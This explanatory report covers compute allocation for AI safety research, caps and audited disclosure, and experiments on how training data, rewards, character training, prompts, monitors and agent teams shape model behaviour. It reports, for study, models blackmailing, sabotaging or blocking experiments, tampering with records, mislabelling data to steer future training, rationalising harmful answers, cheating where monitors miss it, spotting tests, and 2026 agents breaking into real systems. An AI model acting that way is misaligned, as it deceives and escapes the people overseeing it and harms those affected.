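Anthropic's best-known figure covers a single week. EconoTimes reports that, for 13–20 July 2026, the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute and AI-led research used about 12 percent. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share even if safety researchers used as many chips as usual.

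Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing, which uses a different total, that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's spending on compute. The rest includes running models for internal use as well as research. If research took 70 percent of all compute and safety took 6 percent of research compute, safety would take about 4 percent of all compute.

Constantin explains that OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, which is the riskiest work. The 20 percent is not a share of the company's total compute, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. A job that used to take 100 hours of chip time now takes 120, so monitoring uses a sixth of the new total. If the system covered work that used a quarter of the company's compute, it would add 5 percent to the company's total.

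| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years from 2023 |
| Anthropic's safety work, 6% | Research and development compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's paying customers, at most 27–38% | Spending on all compute | Financial accounts |
| OpenAI's monitoring, about 20% | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

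Monitoring also serves a different purpose from research. A monitor may catch an agent that is misbehaving today, whereas research may produce a method that makes next year's agents safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists expanded monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, separately from alignment research. A company could devote a lot of compute to one and neglect the other.

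Measuring safety effort by compute can understate it. A researcher who spends a month thinking of a better test, or reading records of how a model misbehaved, uses very little compute. A company might also make a model safer during the same training run that makes it more capable, and may count the whole run as capability research.

Measuring compute is useful mainly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and hours but can't easily judge whether a safety team has good ideas.

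### How safety research lowers the danger in Gan's model

Gan treats the results of safety research as a stock of knowledge, S, that starts at zero and never shrinks. A company with a fraction s of all its compute in safety research adds to the stock each month by

0.086 × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

At the baseline safety share of 5 percent, y is 1. Half of that comes from learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share doubles that part.

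A stock S of knowledge multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−S). At the baseline safety share of 5 percent, a year of research adds 12 × 0.086 ≈ 1.03 to S, which reduces later hazard to e^(−1.03), or about 36 percent of what it would have been without that research. If the company raises its safety share to 20 percent, y becomes ½ + ½ × 2 = 1.5. A year of research then adds about 1.55 to S and reduces later hazard to about 21 percent.

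| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning | Later hazard after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 2 | 0.13 |

The first 5 percent of compute speeds up learning as much as the next 15. Doubling the baseline speed takes nine times as much compute. Gan notes that in 2024 a group led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the research compute in Gan's baseline would be about 18 percent of all compute, close to the 20 percent row.

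These results depend on how much safety research needs dedicated compute, which Gan assumes is half. If 90 percent of baseline learning needed none, the same increase from 5 to 20 percent would lower later hazard only from 0.36 to 0.32, and a company would do better to hire more people or study its existing models more carefully.

Gan also chose the monthly rate of 0.086, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for strict regulation. Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

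Learning in the model also depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months, so a company that keeps its safety share at 5 percent has eight times as much compute for safety research after 18 months, but learns no faster. If more compute did speed up learning, existing safety shares would achieve more over time than the model predicts, and raising them might be less urgent.

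### Taking the compute from customers

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan's allocation paper examines which source requires giving up less, for a single company under a regulator. The regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the value of the services customers would have received during the 18-month period.

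With that budget, the company can cut customers' share of compute from 45 to about 35 percent and raise the safety share from 5 to about 15 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, assuming they give up their least valuable uses first. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so every new level of capability arrives on its original date.

Under Gan's formulas, keeping the safety share at about 15 percent throughout lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent. Spending the safety compute early lowers it further, to 51 percent. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so knowledge gained in the first year comes in time to protect against nearly all of it. Customers also lose less if their compute is cut early, because models are weaker then and the company has less compute to serve them.

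When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. Total hazard falls by nearly half in both cases. The result is within one percentage point of the best Gan found among the tested rules that also allow cuts to capability research.

This is a large benefit in exchange for roughly a tenth of customers' services, but the calculation leaves out the cost to the company. The model has no prices and takes the growth of compute as given. A real company that took a fifth of its customers' compute would lose revenue it needs to buy chips, and might lose some customers permanently. Its chief executive could therefore find the policy very expensive even if a regulator considered it a small sacrifice.

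### When capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn but also adds months of running models at each level of capability. In Gan's main case, the extra time to learn matters more, so moving a unit of compute to safety research removes about 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

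The delay costs customers something too. They wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much of that compute they could use. Gan compares how much hazard each source removes for each unit of customer services lost:

| Compute that customers can use after the period | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
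|---|---|---|
| All that capability research frees (95% of the total) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| No more than their original share (45%) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers could use all the freed compute, cutting their services now would harm them less than delay would. If they could use none of it, delay would do them little harm, and some compute should come from capability research too. Customer services and capability research are equally good sources of compute if customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute after the period.

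As the safety programme grows, taking compute from capability research also begins to lose less value than taking it from customers. Each further cut to customer services removes something customers value more, while the loss from slowing research doesn't rise in the same way. If customers could lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, taking the next unit of compute from capability research loses less value, however much compute customers could use later.

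A company that already does a lot of capability research has even more reason to cut it, because taking away one percentage point of compute then causes less delay. Gan calculates that once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from the alternative, even if customers could use all the compute freed.

Gan thinks Anthropic is above that level because its 2026 accounts list at least 73 percent of compute spending under uses other than serving paying customers. But those uses include safety research and internal use as well as capability research. Gan's range for paying customers also goes as high as 38 percent, which would leave only 62 percent for everything else. Anthropic is probably so close to the threshold that whether it is above depends on how its accountants classify a few large projects.

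### When rivals speed up

A single regulated company keeps to the speed the regulator allows, but companies in a race choose their own speed, and that choice depends partly on the share of compute they spend on safety. In Gan's racing paper, three companies accept another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard, which starts at about 1.39, by at least 0.083. When a larger safety share has taught them more about safety, a month of delay removes less hazard, so they go faster.

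Gan considers a rule that makes every company devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research but doesn't restrict the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. That figure matches a race in which each company puts all its remaining compute into capability research and finishes in about 16 months instead of 18. If the companies had kept capability research at 50 percent of their compute, the same formulas would give about a 46 percent chance, so racing faster cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

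No real company would stop serving its customers to do this. The model leaves customers out of the payoff, so it may overestimate how much faster companies would go. But companies with better safety methods might also take risks that the model leaves out, such as giving their agents more access to the internet.

Speed matters far more in these results than the share of compute used for safety. With a common rule on speed and the original 5 percent for safety, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. Raising the safety share to 25 percent lowers it only a little further, to 4.1 percent. Companies moving that slowly have years to learn, so they gain less from learning faster. A regulator who could not make them wait that long would have more reason to ask for a larger safety share.

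### A cap on capability research

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed limiting capability research directly. Companies would first publish how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then reduce the share used for capability research and give more to customers and safety research.

In an invented disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, while 7 percent sits idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training, so it counts towards capability. The company then cuts capability's total to 20 percent, which lets it give customers 51 percent, and other research and safeguard classifiers 11 percent each.

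Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They expect the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Gan's formulas give a similar but somewhat shorter delay. In them, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute roughly halves its speed at any given date and level of capability. A period that would have lasted 18 months then lasts about nine months longer, rather than 18, because total compute keeps growing. The two estimates may start from different levels of capability, so they agree only roughly, but neither implies that a 15 percent cap would add several years.

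In Gan's baseline, companies spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Adding the cap lowers that chance to about 58 percent. Holding the safety share at 15 percent while research continues at full speed helps about as much. Doing both would lower the chance to about 36 percent, because safety researchers would learn faster and have more time to learn.

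### Checking the figures

A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the type of work, the chips and hours used, and who started it. It would then convert usage on different chips to a common unit and classify each job, partly with AI and partly by hand. Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research.

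They warn that this basic method would be too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. A company could use chips the auditor doesn't know about, or label capability research as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, and its research would be about 18 percent faster than the cap allowed.

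Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, even if the plan doesn't mention compute. For example, if a government banned companies from using a new model for their own research until six months after they finished training it, a company could secretly break the ban by running the model on chips it hadn't reported.

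Companies could publish verified figures before any government requires them. Anthropic took a step in this direction by publishing an estimate for one week in July, the only such estimate made public so far. The company plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor its measurements.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A cap works only if an auditor can tell which jobs fall under it. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capability work. Cutting the work the definition covers should substantially slow AI progress, the slowdown should persist even if companies relabel or adjust what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

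The simplest definition that passes all three tests would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would give companies no reason to use the remaining compute for safety research or customers. They want to protect customers' access partly because it spreads power and gives outsiders information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping their exceptions for narrow safety work or product development if those exceptions proved too hard to police.

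A clever idea that takes an afternoon to test on a few chips uses almost none of the capped compute, so it hardly matters how the auditor classifies it. This is sensible for a speed limit, but it means the published safety share could miss some of the most useful safety work.

Larsen and Dean count a job as capability work if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples include running experiments to improve algorithms, training stronger models, and generating or filtering training data. A filter that keeps a model from learning about biological threats could fall under the cap if it also improved the rest of the training data.

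Such a strict rule makes cheating harder but discourages some good research. If a method for making models more honest also made them better at science, testing it would use compute the company could otherwise spend on pure capability work. Companies might then prefer safety projects with no commercial use, even if other safety projects were more valuable. A looser rule would make cheating easier, because almost any experiment that makes a model more reliable can pass as safety research.

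Gan finds that this overlap matters for regulators too. In the model, there is little downside to committing to fixed shares of compute before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, the fixed safety share can speed up the progress it was meant to make less dangerous.

Inspectors wouldn't need to decide whether an experiment was about safety if governments regulated a use of compute that is easier to recognise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, during a temporary pause, governments could require companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. But this rule would also stop compute-intensive safety research, so the companies would learn less during the pause.

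California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, takes another approach. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, it would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The cap would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous year and had trained at least one very large model.

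The bill would also make these developers wait a set period before using a new model to automate their frontier research. Meanwhile, they could still sell it, test it and use it for safety and security work. With only the cap, a company could make up some of the lost speed by giving its researchers better AI help, and the waiting period would limit that. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so they aren't neutral judges of how well it would work.

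### What one company can change by itself

A company can move compute from serving customers to safety research without falling behind technically, because its capability research continues at the same speed. The benefit to everyone else depends on whether it shares the results. Suppose one of Gan's three racing companies adopts the early safety programme that lowers risk from 75 to 51 percent for a single company. If it keeps the results to itself, it removes nearly half of its own third of the hazard, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls only to about 69 percent.

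If the company published its methods and its rivals could use them immediately, the chance could fall to 51 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because methods developed for one company's models may not work on another's, and the rivals might respond by speeding up. Even so, publishing safety research is one of the few things a company can do alone to make its rivals' systems safer without helping them much in the race, unless the research also improves capability.

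A company loses much more by cutting capability research on its own, since it gives up much of its chance of winning. A common cap removes that disadvantage. It also stops companies from responding to better safety methods by moving even more compute into capability research, which no single company can stop its rivals from doing. Verified disclosure would help with both problems, because a company is more likely to accept a cap if it can see that its rivals are keeping to it.

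A national cap binds only the companies in that country. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown in the United States alone might be enough. They disagree mostly about how quickly safety researchers could learn to align superintelligence, which Gan has to assume in the model. If Lifland is right, American companies could follow a strict cap and still not have enough time to make the risk very small unless China accepted a similar limit.

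## How much do design choices change what AI systems do?

Safety research lowers risk only if engineers use its results to build systems that behave differently. Engineers can make changes at several points, from the text a model first learns from to the way several copies of it share a job. Experiments that change one design choice and keep the rest fixed are especially useful, because competition and company priorities cannot explain the result. Many have found large effects, though these often shrink in situations unlike those in training.

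### Training data

In a first stage called *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Some of that text is about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people. When developers later ask the model to act as an AI assistant, it may imitate the AIs in that text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All four learned from web text, but the researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's data and added invented documents about AI to the data for two others. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the text and described AI systems behaving either well or badly when a lot was at stake. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers wrote no matching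 documents for about a third of the questions, to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

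Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked on both sets of questions. All four models then received the same further training as assistants. Afterward, with a system prompt instructing it to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on added documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

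These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the result looks weaker in a more realistic setting. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on some of the same documents about good or bad AI, and then on mathematics and coding. The documents still had the expected effect on multiple-choice answers, but in conversations it made little consistent difference which kind the model had been trained on. When the models acted as agents, neither version clearly differed from one trained without the documents. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion, so the effect might have lasted better with more documents.

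Later training can also undo what a model learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trade routes in a fictional world. They first trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, even when doing so costs them money. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. If 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13 percent.

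In conversation, though, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a company that only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

In another experiment, they left two of the seven rules out of the worked examples. The large model followed those two rules 53 percent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 percent if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. Reading about a rule therefore helps a model follow it in new cases, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues used a simpler training process than the leading companies do, so those companies' models may retain their principles better.

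### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever raises its score, so a model rewarded for persuading an audience may learn to exaggerate.

Rewards can also improve behaviour well beyond the tasks in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small number of conversations into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. These conversations rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one with the same starting point and amount of training compute. Many of the benchmarks measure overlapping things, so their results are not independent, but the benchmarks include tests of deception and cheating that look nothing like the training conversations.

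A version that learned these traits only from conversations about health also improved on tests unrelated to health. Another version, which had no health or science conversations in its added data, still improved on health tests. When the researchers told the main model to adopt a harmful persona, it complied less than the comparison model.

Training that fixes one fault can worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven ways of training models to give similar answers to related questions, using 108 models with deliberately introduced faults. The training generally reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made models more sycophantic. A developer who tested only for reward hacking would have counted the training as a safety improvement.

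### Written principles and character training

A model specification affects a model's behavior only when developers train the model with it. They can train it on documents about the specification's principles, on example answers that follow them, or by rewarding answers that another AI judges to comply. Developers call this *character training* when the aim is a stable set of dispositions.

Training an AI on examples of good behaviour seems to work better when the examples include the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. After they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up very similar opportunities, the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the AI in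 the transcripts also reasoned carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The researchers trained a model on conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

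*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training a model on examples that followed a constitution, which made it safer even on categories of harm that the researchers had left out of training. However, the ranking of constitutions based on different ethical perspectives could change as the tests grew less familiar. A company that picks its principles by their results on familiar tests may therefore pick the wrong ones.

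Good character is harder to preserve when later training rewards bad behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow constitutions with instructions to avoid harm and never cheat on an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of these requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps without character training, compared with 60 percent at the same point with it. After 120 steps, the two shares were nearly equal.

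The character-trained models had retained their rules. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they wrote reasons why the rules did not apply. In one case, the reason was that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this before 34 percent of its harmful answers.

Character training kept some of its effect on other tasks. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since no company sets out to reward harmful answers, but companies can accidentally reward cheating when a test is flawed.

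Khursheed and colleagues also compared three constitutions with the same rules. One justified the rules by America's interests, one said only that they were binding, and one gave no reason. The choice of constitution made little difference. This seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, but they added ethical reasoning to the examples themselves, which probably teaches a model more than changing the justification for a list of rules. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

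### System prompts

A system prompt changes a model's instructions without changing its parameters, so a developer can write one in an afternoon and withdraw it the same day. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

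Small changes of wording can have very large effects, including unintended ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, that AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that the company would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. Its error rate was 16.7 percent when it was told this about the "compliant" label instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change cut the error rate from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

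A stricter definition of compliance lowered Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. But the model then gave no usable label in 75.6 percent of cases, mostly because it refused to choose one. A company that trained models on these labels would have replaced wrong data with missing data, which is an improvement because missing data is easy to notice.

Training limits how far a prompt can move a model. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models 20 business decisions in which one option was more cautious or ethical, such as whether to stop a food production line when contamination is legal but rising. Park then added a sentence or two about shareholders, a financial crisis or threats from competitors. Before its final training as an assistant, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 decisions, and the added pressure reversed that preference in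 20 of 30 cases. After that training, it favoured the cautious option in 19, and the pressure reversed that preference in only 5 of 57 cases.

Park explains this with a measure of how far a model's behaviour must shift before it is as likely to choose one option as the other. If it chooses the cautious option with probability p under a neutral prompt, the shift is

d = ½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

The value of d is 0.51 when p is 90 percent and 1.61 when p is 99 percent, so a few extra percentage points of initial caution make a preference much harder to reverse. In the trained Llama model, pressure reversed 4 of the 10 decisions where d was below 1 and none of the 9 where d was higher. The training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold conversations, so its resistance to pressure may not be due entirely to safety training.

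A prompt may also fail to repair damage done in training. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for harmful answers, then put the constitution back in its instructions. The model still gave far more harmful answers than it had before that training.

### Filters

A filter doesn't change the model's own tendencies, but it can stop some of them from causing harm by blocking or flagging suspicious requests, answers or actions. When misbehaviour is rare, even a good filter raises many false alarms.

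Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of cheating by coding agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest jobs. If one job in 1,000 involves cheating, then in 100,000 jobs the monitor catches 80 of the 100 cheating jobs and flags about 2,000 honest ones. Reviewers would have to check about 26 flagged jobs to find each real case.

Filters and training can also work against each other. Khursheed and colleagues calibrated three AI monitors to a false-alarm rate of 2 percent on honest work. On one set of coding tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the cheating by character-trained models than by the original model. The character-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Similarly, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an OpenAI model released in 2026 did better than its predecessor on alignment tests but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

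The two can also support each other. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. This lets the company be stricter with those few people without refusing the same requests from everyone else.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split a job among several copies of a model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They tested five Claude models, usually running each model about 30 times in each set-up.

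In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

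The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 or less with the two weaker models. In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. There, the gap between teams and single agents was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how safely a team will act from the behaviour of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

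Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. If they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their part of the job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Among runs with the same record of testing, finding harm and trying to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. In the news task, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

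Some obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat helped a little with two of the models on the sepsis task, and having agents review each other's work generally failed to close the gap with single agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. It brought teams roughly level with single agents in both tasks, except for an 8-point gap with Opus 4.6 on the news recommender.

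All of this came from changing the agents' instructions and the way they worked together, without retraining any model. In tests with teams that wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped in much the same way. All the tests used only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may need different remedies.

### How much do companies' models differ?

Comparing models from different companies is less precise, because the models differ in data, rewards and much else. But it shows how widely behaviour varies among systems that compete in the same market. In Pham and colleagues' racing game, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 to 83 percent across models.

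Lynch and colleagues found an even wider spread when they put models in charge of a fictional founder's laptop. The founder is closing his company and has moved $35,000 to his own account. The researchers counted how often each model changed or created company records in a way that could hide evidence of the transfer.

| Company | Runs with record tampering, out of 20 for each model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6: 0; Opus 4.8: 1; Opus 4.5: 2; Opus 4.7: 3; Opus 4.6: 8 |
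| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6; Gemini 3 Flash: 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 13; GPT-5.4: 17 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 17 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 20 |

Chance cannot explain the gap between the extremes. A model with no tampering in 20 runs could plausibly have a true rate of up to about 16 percent, and one that tampered every time could have a rate as low as 84 percent. Most neighboring models in the table are too close to rank. Google's models ranged from 0 to 13, so knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict what it will do.

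Anthropic staff took part in this research, and the Claude models did well in this scenario. They did worst in the labelling experiment, where five of them gave the wrong label 62 to 86 percent of the time, compared with at most 14 percent for models from other companies. In another scenario, where the model objected to an experiment it was supposed to run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while 11 other models did so once in 220 runs combined. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as a general ranking, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them on particular models.

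Models from one company can also change a lot between versions. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped.

In some situations, different companies' models behave almost identically. Under neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose the cautious option in all of Park's 1,000 trials per model. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini reversed its preference in 25 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7 percent. A customer who tried both on ordinary questions might think it didn't matter which one to buy. However, a choice between two options leaves little room for variety, so the matching results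 under neutral prompts are only weak evidence of how similar the models' longer answers would be.

Models from different companies can also share faults. In the scenario with the objectionable experiment, all 12 models, from six companies, sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission, though nearly all of them told the team. This may be because companies train on overlapping web text and use similar methods. If so, customers cannot avoid such a fault by switching to a rival, but a better method could improve every company's models once others adopted it.

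### What the 2026 break-ins say about design

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real outside systems during tests. The companies publish different principles, and according to Lynch and colleagues, Google has published nothing for Gemini comparable to Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The incidents have several possible explanations besides written principles making no difference.

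One possible explanation is weak design, meaning that developers wrote sensible principles but failed to train models to follow them. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, so it may not have applied equally to every model the company tested.

Shared training methods are another possibility. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for breaking rules may have contributed. They note that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of scope, and that a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. This reasoning resembles the excuses that the character-trained models made in the researchers' experiment. But the researchers produced those excuses by deliberately rewarding harmful answers in a much smaller model, and nobody has shown that the companies'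 training had the same effect.

The companies may also have shared a careless practice. Several were testing powerful hacking agents without secure enough isolation, and a model can break into a real system only if its test environment has a way out. OpenAI later decided to cut its frontier training off from the live internet, which protects outsiders even if the model's character hasn't improved.

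The break-ins suggest that publishing good principles is not enough, but they are poor evidence that design doesn't matter, since isolation and training methods are both design choices. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give differently trained models the same hacking tests in the same sealed environment and count how often each tried to get out. They would also need to know how many tests ended without a break-in, since a company that runs ten times as many tests will probably have more incidents even if its models are no more prone to them.

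### From behaviour to catastrophe

Even a large, well-measured improvement in behaviour may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic calls its automated audits "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 12 of 20 runs of the scenario with the objectionable experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in an evaluation. If training makes a model better at recognising tests, its scores can improve while its behaviour outside tests stays the same.

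Tests are also too few to rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million similar situations in real use would produce about 3,000 failures. Most would probably do little damage, but a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The benefit of a lower failure rate depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose 1,000 agents each get one opportunity to escape their developers' control, and better training cuts the chance that an agent tries from 22 to 3 percent. If any attempt would succeed, at least one agent almost certainly escapes in either case, so the improvement achieves practically nothing. If other safeguards stop all but one attempt in 100,000, the chance of an escape falls from about 0.2 to 0.03 percent, which removes most of the danger.

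In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, a drop of four fifths. Companies in Gan's racing model start with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all of the hazard in that model fell by four fifths, the chance would be about 24 percent. If only a tenth of the hazard came from the tendency measured in the experiment, and only that part fell, the chance would still be about 72 percent. No experiment has measured how much of the hazard comes from this tendency, and the share may change as systems become far more capable and harder to align.

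## Does competition cancel the choices designers make?

A safer design reduces risk only if companies keep using it, and a company may drop it if customers prefer something else. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects market forces and regulation to shape the values of future AIs more than their developers' own values do. Companies generally give customers what they want, since those that refuse lose business to competitors, and laws restrict them further. Barnett saw both market forces and regulation influence products such as GPT-4, and he sees no strong reason for that influence to weaken as AI becomes more capable.

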